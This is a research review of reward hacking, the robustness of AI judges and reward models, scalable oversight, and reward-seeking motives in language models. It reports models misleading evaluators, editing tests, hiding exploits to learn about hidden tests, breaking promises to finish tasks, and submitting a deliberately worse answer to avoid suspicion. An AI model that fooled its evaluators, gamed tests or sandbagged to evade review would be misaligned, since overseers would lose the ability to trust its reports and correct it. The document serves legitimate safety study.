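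This seemed to show that a standard training recipe teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued that the recipe was far from standard. The training program had cut the stories so short that the policy could not have worked out the right answer to about 87 per cent of the questions, and the reward models never received the stories. A policy trained under those conditions can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

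They repeated one of the three experiments with full instead of shortened stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. As the policy's score rose, its accuracy also rose, from 49 to 72 per cent, and they found no sign that it was exploiting the reward model. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the score rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain a policy on the programming task, where the shortening affected about a third of the problems.

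Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't read everything. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the story from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the policy should also have to answer without it. The experiment is still good evidence that policies can learn to persuade when neither they nor their evaluators can tell what is true, but it is much weaker evidence about training in which honest work is possible and earns a higher score.

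*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After training on human feedback, more than 80 per cent of answers received the highest rating, and vague or empty language became more common. On political questions, the use of weasel words rose by about 10 per cent.

### Stumbling on errors and seeking them

Most of the policies described here were already producing the errors that training rewarded, so they didn't have to search for their evaluator's mistakes as the agent in Turner and Baker's argument does. The Qwen policy invented details in 83 per cent of tests before it was trained against a reward model, and the robot was already opening the wrong drawer. The original policy exploited the loopholes that Lyu and colleagues studied so rarely that it had to be taught to do so, and two of the biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted went unexploited.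 Wang, Du and colleagues searched 46,500 outputs for text addressed to the evaluator and found no genuine example.

Before seeding, the policy of Lyu and colleagues would have used one of the 14 loopholes about once every 36 training steps. An agent that understood the judge and deliberately sought its errors could use one in its first answer, even if it had never written anything like it before. Exposure would then be useless as a warning, because it measures what a policy does by habit. The drawer rule would also fail, because it relies on a sample of what the policy did before training.

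Repeated selection can produce behaviour that resembles planning without any plan, which could explain some of the results that look purposeful. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment passed tests that the policy had never seen, but a policy rewarded for passing simple tests will probably pass other simple tests. If answers do cluster just below an audit threshold, that could be because training penalised the ones just above it.

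Wang, Tian and colleagues expect such selection to produce something closer to an active search for flaws in the evaluator. They suggest that a policy that learns many separate shortcuts may also learn what they have in common, and begin to treat the evaluator as something to exploit. Evidence from tool-using agents gives this some support. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The paper calls the comparison suggestive and warns against drawing general conclusions from such rates. *BenchShield* (2026) describes agents that explored their environment early in a run, did some legitimate work, and typically tried to exploit the scoring only after the halfway point.

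An agent that inspects its surroundings and later uses what it found is doing more than repeating an answer that happened to score well, although training could also have reinforced the exploring as a habit. The policies in the controlled experiments mostly answered in a single attempt, and nearly all the language models among them had 8 billion parameters or fewer. They had little opportunity to study their evaluators, and probably little ability, so their failure to seek out the evaluators' errors is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do.

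## Whether stronger evaluators withstand optimisation

Shah's proposal allows the evaluator to make mistakes, as long as the policy can't exploit them. Developers could try to prevent exploitation by using a larger judge, combining several judges, having the judge work out its own answer, updating the evaluator as the policy changes, or giving the judge a critic. Researchers have trained policies against evaluators of all these kinds. Each method reduced or delayed exploitation in at least one experiment, but only judges that could solve the problems on their own came close to ending it.

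### Larger judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. A fixed language model judged their solutions without seeing the correct answers, and its confidence that a solution was right served as the reward. Wang tried eight judges, in 12 combinations with the two policies. The smaller policy solved 33 per cent of the test problems before training, and did as follows with seven of the judges:

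| Judge (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Test problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (1.5 billion) | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen (3 billion) | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen (7 billion) | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama (3 billion) | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo (1 billion) | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo (7 billion) | 27% | 89% | 21% |

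In every model family the larger judge withstood optimisation better, but the policy stayed as accurate as before only with the largest Qwen judge. With the middle Qwen judge, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent while the policy's accuracy fell. Size did not reliably predict robustness across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted 47, 76 and 89 per cent of wrong answers by the end. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions containing a slip. One was correct until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

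The judges didn't cause all of this. When Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead, the larger one improved by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller one by only 2.2, which could be chance. The smaller policy may have had little to learn from such a short training run. But it didn't get noticeably worse with this reward, so the falls to 9 and 2 per cent do seem to come from the judges.

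Shah and Christiano want the evaluator to be smarter than the policy, which suggests that its lead over the policy is what matters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also expect exploitation to get worse when the evaluator is weaker than the policy (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). If the lead matters, developers have to improve the evaluator every time they improve the policy. They would not have to if only the evaluator's own ability mattered, because an evaluator good enough for one policy should then remain good enough for a more capable one.

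Wang tried to separate the two explanations by comparing the smaller policy under the middle Qwen judge with the larger policy under the largest. The middle judge had the greater lead in size, with about six times its policy's parameters, compared with five times for the largest judge. But its policy fooled it about 3.5 times sooner, and more thoroughly. Across all 12 combinations, the depth of exploitation also correlated more strongly with how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start (−0.69) than with its lead (−0.30).

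With only 12 combinations, the difference between those correlations could be chance. Wang also tested no judge clearly weaker than its policy, which is the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. The only judge smaller than its policy solved about as many problems as the policy did. Kenton and colleagues observed faster exploitation when they weakened their judge, but this reduced both the judge's ability and its lead over the policy, so their result fits both explanations.

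### Several judges together

A panel of judges might catch errors that a single judge misses. Coste and colleagues proposed panels of reward models in 2023, and later that year Eisenstein and colleagues found that panels reduce exploitation without eliminating it. A panel can't remove errors that its members share, so its value depends on whether training against one judge produces answers that the others also score too highly.

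In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers, and learn to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, so that it would get only about 21 per cent right. After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94 per cent of its answers, up from 72 per cent, but its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

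Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Their false-positive rates rose from 48 to 57 per cent for a Llama judge, from 76 to 92 per cent for a Gemma judge and from 57 to 77 per cent for a larger Qwen judge. Zhou then formed a panel that accepted an answer only if the original Qwen judge, the Llama judge and the Gemma judge all accepted it. On average over three runs, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 44 to 65 per cent.

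The three judges' errors overlapped only a little more than they would have by chance. In one run, 581 wrong answers got past all three, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. The panel failed mainly because the same training had made each judge easier to fool.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 per cent, with no gain in accuracy. A fourth judge, which Zhou had kept out of the training, accepted 85 per cent of wrong answers, up from 56 per cent. A policy that has to satisfy several judges at once apparently learns to be more convincing in general.

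Wang found less of this carry-over. Wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge almost never fooled a Llama judge, and those that fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it only some of the time. This may be because a weak judge has faults that no other judge shares, while a strong judge accepts only answers that would look right to almost anyone. If so, errors carry over most between strong judges, which are the ones developers would most like to use.

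How much a policy can gain by fooling a judge also depends on how often the policy is wrong. The amount by which the judge overstates the policy's accuracy is

share of wrong answers × false-positive rate − share of right answers × rate at which the judge rejects right answers

so it can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the policies reason before answering, they got 76 to 88 per cent of the problems right, and the overstatement after training was only 9 to 13 percentage points. On a factual test where the policy was already right 89 per cent of the time, training didn't inflate the scores at all. Exploitation isn't inevitable on hard tasks either, because a Gemma policy learned to fool its judge in three runs out of five and showed no sign of it in the other two.

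### Judges that work out the answer first

Zhou had more success changing how a single judge worked. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer when in doubt achieved little, and it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. Both cases used the same model, which could see the policy's answer throughout.

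A judge that works independently will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7 per cent. The actual rate was 72 per cent, so the judge was clearly deferring to the answers it was shown instead of checking them. Zhou also trained policies with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and then compared the two answers. In checks after each round of training, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

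Independent solving works only when a task has a final answer that the judge can compare with its own, and when the judge can solve the task. Zhou tested the method on programming problems, drawing 16 programs for each problem and keeping one that the judge rated highly. An 8-billion-parameter judge overstated the success rate of the chosen programs by 38 percentage points, and by 23 when it had to write its own solution first. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, writing a solution first raised the overstatement from 59 to 64 points. Independent solving can therefore replace human answer keys on tasks the judge can solve reliably, but it can't help a judge oversee work beyond its ability.

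A judge can reason before it scores a response, even when the request is open-ended and has no single answer to compare the response with. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reasoned with judges that gave only a score. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. They trained Qwen judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores, then trained three policies against these judges on a wide range of user requests.

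All the policies trained with score-only judges eventually scored poorly with the gold judge, even though most were getting the highest possible score from their training judge. Larger judges only delayed the decline and raised the peak gold score. Neither a KL divergence penalty nor giving the judges written criteria for each request prevented it. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, fastest after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

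Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. A Llama policy, for example, consistently failed to do what the user had asked and surrounded its useless answers with text that made them look justified. The trick also worked on other judges. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, this small policy beat a Gemini model about 90 per cent of the time and outranked several leading models of 2025. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

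The reasoning judges had learned by copying the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left out this copying, policies trained with reasoning judges did as badly with the gold judge as those trained with score-only judges. Perhaps the judges picked up the gold judge's flaws along with its reasoning, so that responses exploiting those flaws scored highly with both. Similarity to the gold model might also explain why policies trained with verdict-only judges did better with the gold model in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, where the gold model also gave only verdicts.

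Tests on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the largest score-only judge scored 87.8 and the smaller of the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9. Based on these scores, a developer would have expected similar results from training with either judge, or slightly better ones with the score-only judge.

### Evaluators that change with the policy

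Developers could retrain the reward model as the policy changes, but retraining all of it at every step would take too much compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called R2M that needs less. The reward model receives the policy's internal activations as well as its answers, and after each training step R2M updates only the small part of the reward model that combines the two and produces a score.

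The reward model's accuracy on a set of preference data rose from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 per cent after training alongside a Qwen policy, and to 78.6 per cent after training alongside a Llama policy. The policies improved too. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot test scored by a language model, the Llama policy won 38.2 per cent of comparisons, up from 30.2 per cent with a fixed reward model.

This process uses no new human judgements, however. For each request, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the answer it already scored highest to the one it scored lowest. If the reward model overrates confident prose, this could easily strengthen the error. Huang, Xia and colleagues also tried a simpler version that updated the reward model from its own scores without reading the policy's activations. In a summarisation task, the resulting policy won 66.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 75.3 per cent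 for a policy trained with a fixed reward model. The full method reached 81.6 per cent, so the activations seem to supply useful information, but the results don't show whether they can correct a consistent error in the reward model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, revise the whole scoring system instead. Every five training steps, an AI agent examines the policy's recent answers and the scores they received. If it finds a fault, it proposes several changes, which may affect the criteria, the way of scoring or the way the system combines scores. EvoRS tries each change on the same recent answers and adopts the best one, or none if nothing helps. Li and colleagues compared this with a fixed list of criteria on writing and role-playing tasks:

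| Scoring system | Writing quality | Writing answers that exploit the scoring | Role-play quality | Role-play answers that exploit the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed criteria | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Revised every five steps | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |
| Final version, used from the start | 56.3 | – | 60.6 | – |

The last row shows that using the final scoring system from the beginning worked hardly better than using the original criteria, even though the final system includes every correction. A scoring system seems to need to fit what the policy is doing at the time, which supports improving the evaluator and the agent together. However, the quality scores come from three language-model judges, and the exploitation rates count only patterns that the researchers had listed in advance. Liu and colleagues' policies show how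 a new trick could go undetected by both measures.

### Training on attacks

Developers can also look for an evaluator's weaknesses before the policy finds them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models on text that attacks generated to fool them, and used those reward models to train Llama policies. These policies stayed closer to their starting point than policies trained with ordinary reward models. A language-model judge preferred them, but increasing the adversarial training from medium to high strength made no significant difference.

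In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one model learns to exploit the reward model and another learns to recognise the exploits. The second model then reduces the reward for suspicious answers while the policy trains. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative answers, covering 13 kinds of exploit, and found severe failures on some kinds. It then removed the features associated with these exploits from each model's final scoring step. This needs less computation than the adversarial method and made the models more robust than fine-tuning did.

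All three methods rely on examples of exploits, so their value depends heavily on how well they protect against exploits that nobody has found yet. The best evidence comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported an attack that reliably defeated KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though the attacking program generally played poorly. A human expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to fix this vulnerability.

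Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of defence. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker to beat the improved version. KataGo usually learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it had just trained against. But when they trained a new attacker against the final version of KataGo, the new attacker won 81 per cent of its games, and training it took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train that version.

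This new attacker became less effective when KataGo searched more moves before playing. Another attacker, from the last of the nine rounds, still won 42 per cent of its games when KataGo searched very deeply. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the original one. People can see what the attacks have in common and defend against all of them without much trouble, but KataGo had apparently learned to handle only particular versions. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness.

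Go ought to be an easy case for the defender, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the winner is never in doubt. A reward model has to cope with any text, and nobody can be sure of the right score. But the Go attackers could play as many games as they liked against a program that had stopped learning, and a policy doesn't get that opportunity if developers keep updating the evaluator. Patching may therefore be enough in the low-stakes situations that Christiano describes, but it is much less reassuring if a single successful exploit would be a disaster.

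### Judges with a critic

A critic can point out flaws that the judge would have missed, but only if it has knowledge the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates between models without further training. The critic helped reliably when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

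Kenton and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Shah, went further and trained the policy, using competition-style maths problems. They used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. It played both solver and critic. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

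Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text meant to influence the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly constant for much longer, and the solver kept its peak accuracy.

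Peak accuracy was also slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The improvement is small, but keeping it as training continues is valuable, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop.

The critic had to learn alongside the solver, since a fixed critic worked no better than none. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to compare, which resembles Christiano's scheme of rival plans. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster in this setup than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

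A critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge tended to trust longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. They think that debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on easier problems in 2026, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections.

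In the main experiment, the critic learned to object to nearly every solution, even when instructed to confirm correct ones, because agreeing usually meant losing the reward. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and no reply.

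In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, although separate training showed that it could learn to recognise wrong solutions quite accurately. Its difficulty in convincing the judge counts somewhat against the assumption that honesty has the advantage in a debate. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

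### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how far ahead a system can be before its overseer fails. They treat oversight as a game and give each model a rating for each role, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the other side's rating minus the overseer's. At equal ratings the chance is one half, and at a disadvantage of 400 points it is about 9 per cent.

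A developer could oversee a much more capable system in smaller steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, but overseeing is 400 points easier than evading oversight. If skill at both tasks rises point for point with general ability, a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52 per cent because there are more chances to fail. If overseeing is no easier than evading oversight, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps both succeed 6 per cent of the time.

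Engels and colleagues estimated the real ratings by having language models play four games against each other. At a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in a party game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0 per cent in detecting malicious code and 9.4 per cent in a simulated attempt to escape from a laboratory. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge that picks between two sides at random is right half the time. The models played these roles by following instructions and had no training against one another, so the figures don't include the effect of anything a policy would learn about its overseer during training.

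In debate, the judge's own ability mattered more than its lead over the debaters. More capable judges were better at judging, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In the malicious code game, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. More capable attackers didn't hide their code any better, but they more often wrote malicious code that worked. An overseer good enough for today's attackers in that game would therefore have to keep improving as they do.

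## Whether trained policies aim at the evaluator's approval

Turner and Baker's argument is about an agent that wants high scores. Turner's alternative assumes that developers can use scores to train an agent that wants something else. Both depend on how training affects an agent's motives. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour as long as the evaluator is right, because an agent that wants to do good work and one that wants high scores will then act the same way.

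Whether a policy cheats doesn't show whether it aims at the evaluator's approval. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, while reward-seeking means adjusting behaviour to what the policy believes the evaluator rewards. A coding model that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" is reward hacking, but it may have no concept of an evaluator. Most of the loopholes that policies discovered through sampling could be of this kind. A model can also seek reward without hacking, by working out what the evaluator rewards and honestly providing it.

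### A model built to please its reward model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately produced a reward-seeking model. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating Python code that names its variables in the wrong style, or recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional articles, memos and abstracts that presented these errors as real discoveries. Then they rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors, but not the other five.

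The model also began to exploit the other five much more often, although nobody had rewarded it for that. It even exploited errors that it first learned about while answering a question. In one test, it read several news articles, including one that claimed reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks. It then answered a question about an unrelated article and sometimes included a needless code block. Marks and colleagues compared this with its behavior when the article described the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before the reward training, it made almost no difference whose preferences the article described. By the end, the model was clearly more inclined to satisfy those of reward models.

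Rewarding a model for particular exploits can therefore give it a general tendency to please its evaluator. But this model had read fictional documents that described exactly which errors its evaluator made, and the tendency was much weaker when Marks and colleagues left those documents out.

The researchers also trained the model to conceal its aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the training data, and all three succeeded, the fastest in 90 minutes. The fourth could only question the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

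### Swapping the evaluator's preferences

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency in models that nobody had trained to have it. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its evaluator and tested whether its behaviour changed to match.

They chose matters of style with no right answer. A Python program, for example, can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They trained one copy of a model on about 9,200 invented documents about a world in which the evaluator rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how an AI system behaved, so the model had no behaviour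 to imitate. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (comprehension rate if the evaluator wants comprehensions and users want loops) − (comprehension rate if the evaluator wants loops and users want comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the evaluator's favour. A model that follows its users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both the evaluator and its users has a gap of zero. To average over several habits, Højmark and colleagues used the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the difference in rates, because a habit that a model shows almost always or almost never has little room to move in percentage terms.

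In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that aims to please users might similarly assume that users share the evaluator's tastes. The tests therefore need an opposing party, so Højmark and colleagues always used two parties with conflicting preferences, chosen from the evaluator, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation that served as a control.

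To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the evaluator, users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the evaluator. They attribute this to that version rather than to a flaw in the method, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the evaluator before this training and this version had learned its new aim least well.

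Two models trained by Redwood Research, another safety organisation, provided a more independent check. During training on programming tasks, both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short tasks, the average gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to the evaluator's preferences in general.

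### Growth during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering three stylistic habits and every pair of parties, and tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

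The evaluator's average advantage over each of the other three parties grew between the first and last checkpoints, with an estimated probability of nearly 100 per cent. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth in the evaluator's advantage was clear on short tasks but uneven on others. On tasks with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that its advantage over users had grown was only 17 per cent.

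A preference about loops is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the job only by using that tool. One set of documents described an evaluator that rewards finishing the job and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set described an evaluator that rewards honesty and a leadership that demands finishing the job.

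| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, evaluator rewards finishing | Broke its promise, evaluator rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early checkpoint, and almost 70 times as high for the late checkpoint. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

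The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did under the first belief, so that belief didn't make an honest model dishonest. The second belief did change its behaviour, making a model that usually lied keep its promise. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs, perhaps because the documents made honesty more salient regardless of which party favoured it. The difference between the two columns is therefore better evidence than either column alone.

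### Other explanations for the gap

Later checkpoints might simply remember the documents better, and they did mention the documents' claims more often in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still seemed to grow. But on the ten task sets they had added to their original four, this filter left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers. Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation, because the gap also grew when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length.

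The documents about evaluators might also be easier to believe. One commenter noted that an automated evaluator could plausibly reward one kind of quotation mark, but that it would be strange for a company's leadership to have a strict policy on the subject. This difference in plausibility might be even greater for a model with long experience of automated scoring. When Højmark and colleagues asked the checkpoints how realistic the documents looked, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every party. They consider this weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not match what it absorbed in training.

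Evaluators may also be more closely associated with programming than users or executives are. If so, a model that thinks harder about code might think of the evaluator more readily without aiming more for its approval. Giving the model a conflict between what the evaluator prefers and what Python's official style guide recommends would test this, but Højmark and colleagues haven't run that test.

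The commenter who found the leadership's policy strange also suggested, much as Turner has, that reinforcement learning strengthens ideas about tests and success that models already have from ordinary text. Tasks that have visible tests or resemble schoolwork would then activate those ideas. This mostly concerns how reward-seeking could develop, and it fits the results. The commenter also pointed out that the study examined only behaviour, so it can't show which concepts inside the model were responsible.

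Højmark and colleagues got a different result when they stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of training them into the model. Both o3 checkpoints again favoured the evaluator, but the late one didn't do so consistently more than the early one, and did so less in some formats. They think the late checkpoint more often suspected a test, and it was also less responsive to instructions in general. Part of their case against this method is that it didn't show the increase they expected, which is somewhat circular because the increase is what they set out to establish. The results with Redwood's models are a better reason to trust the document-based method, because there it detected a change that cheating had probably caused.

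Training on fake documents may stop working if a more capable model notices that its beliefs about its evaluator are false, and one of the researchers expects that the method may not be enough for future models. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run.

### Reasoning about evaluators

Models sometimes discuss their evaluators openly. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, who also worked on the reward-seeking study, examined this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. A model that does this is like a player in a role-playing game who uses knowledge the character doesn't have.

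Metagaming increased during the same o3 training run, in both alignment and capability tests. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. In at least one test, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase.

A model can think about its evaluator without obeying it. In one test, where the model could submit false answers to a safety board, it thought about oversight more and more during training but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A model can also follow its evaluator's wishes without writing about them, so written reasoning is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking.

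Anthropic has looked for signs of such thoughts inside its models. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, released in June, researchers found that internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were hard, and that these differences grew during training.

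The Fable researchers also suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. However, the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and the model's awareness of the grader usually seemed to be only a passive expectation of being graded. The representation was also less active in deployment. These results support the idea that training makes models attend to their evaluators, but they are much weaker evidence that models put approval first.

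Some models investigate the evaluator as well as think about it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints looked for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of samples. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Using its standard agent software, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested. This behaviour resembles the deliberate search for an evaluator's weaknesses that Turner and Baker discuss. But the models targeted the grading program and tests, which developers can protect, rather than looking for plans that a judge would overrate by mistake.

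### Approval as an end or a means

A model might value approval for its own sake. It might also want approval because a low score could lead developers to modify it, or because a high score could bring it influence later. The gap that Højmark and colleagues report isn't evidence for one of these motives over another, because a model with any of them would follow the evaluator while the evaluator has power over it.

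The difference would matter once that power ended. A model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to continue behaving well. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would have nothing to guide it without an evaluator, and if there were one, it might try to take control of the scoring. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the typical reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, but argues that similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

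Readers of the o3 results disagreed about the model's motive. In one simple test, a user asked the late checkpoint for an odd number, and a stray line in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward an even one. The model answered 4. One commenter argued that behaviour this blatant suggests the model was seeking immediate reward, since a model with long-term plans would avoid giving itself away. One of the researchers replied that the model had never been trained to appear aligned, so it may not have seen exposure as a problem, and that it might also have expected OpenAI to release it anyway.

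A case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is just as hard to interpret. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was clearly thinking about how a reviewer would react, but we can't tell from this why it wanted to avoid suspicion.

Turner and Baker's agent seeks high scores for their own sake. An agent that seeks them as a means to another goal also has an incentive to fool its evaluator, for as long as it needs the approval. But it may avoid exploiting an obvious flaw in the evaluator so as not to draw attention, which would make it harder to catch.

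### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit their rewards also began to misbehave in situations unlike their training tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat the evaluator's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly.

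Inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct the model during training to do the unwanted thing, reduced the wider misbehaviour. A model that exploits its tests is then following its developers' instructions, so it is less likely to learn that defiance is rewarded. The remedy is only partial. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, warns that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model that behaves well in ordinary tests may therefore behave badly elsewhere.

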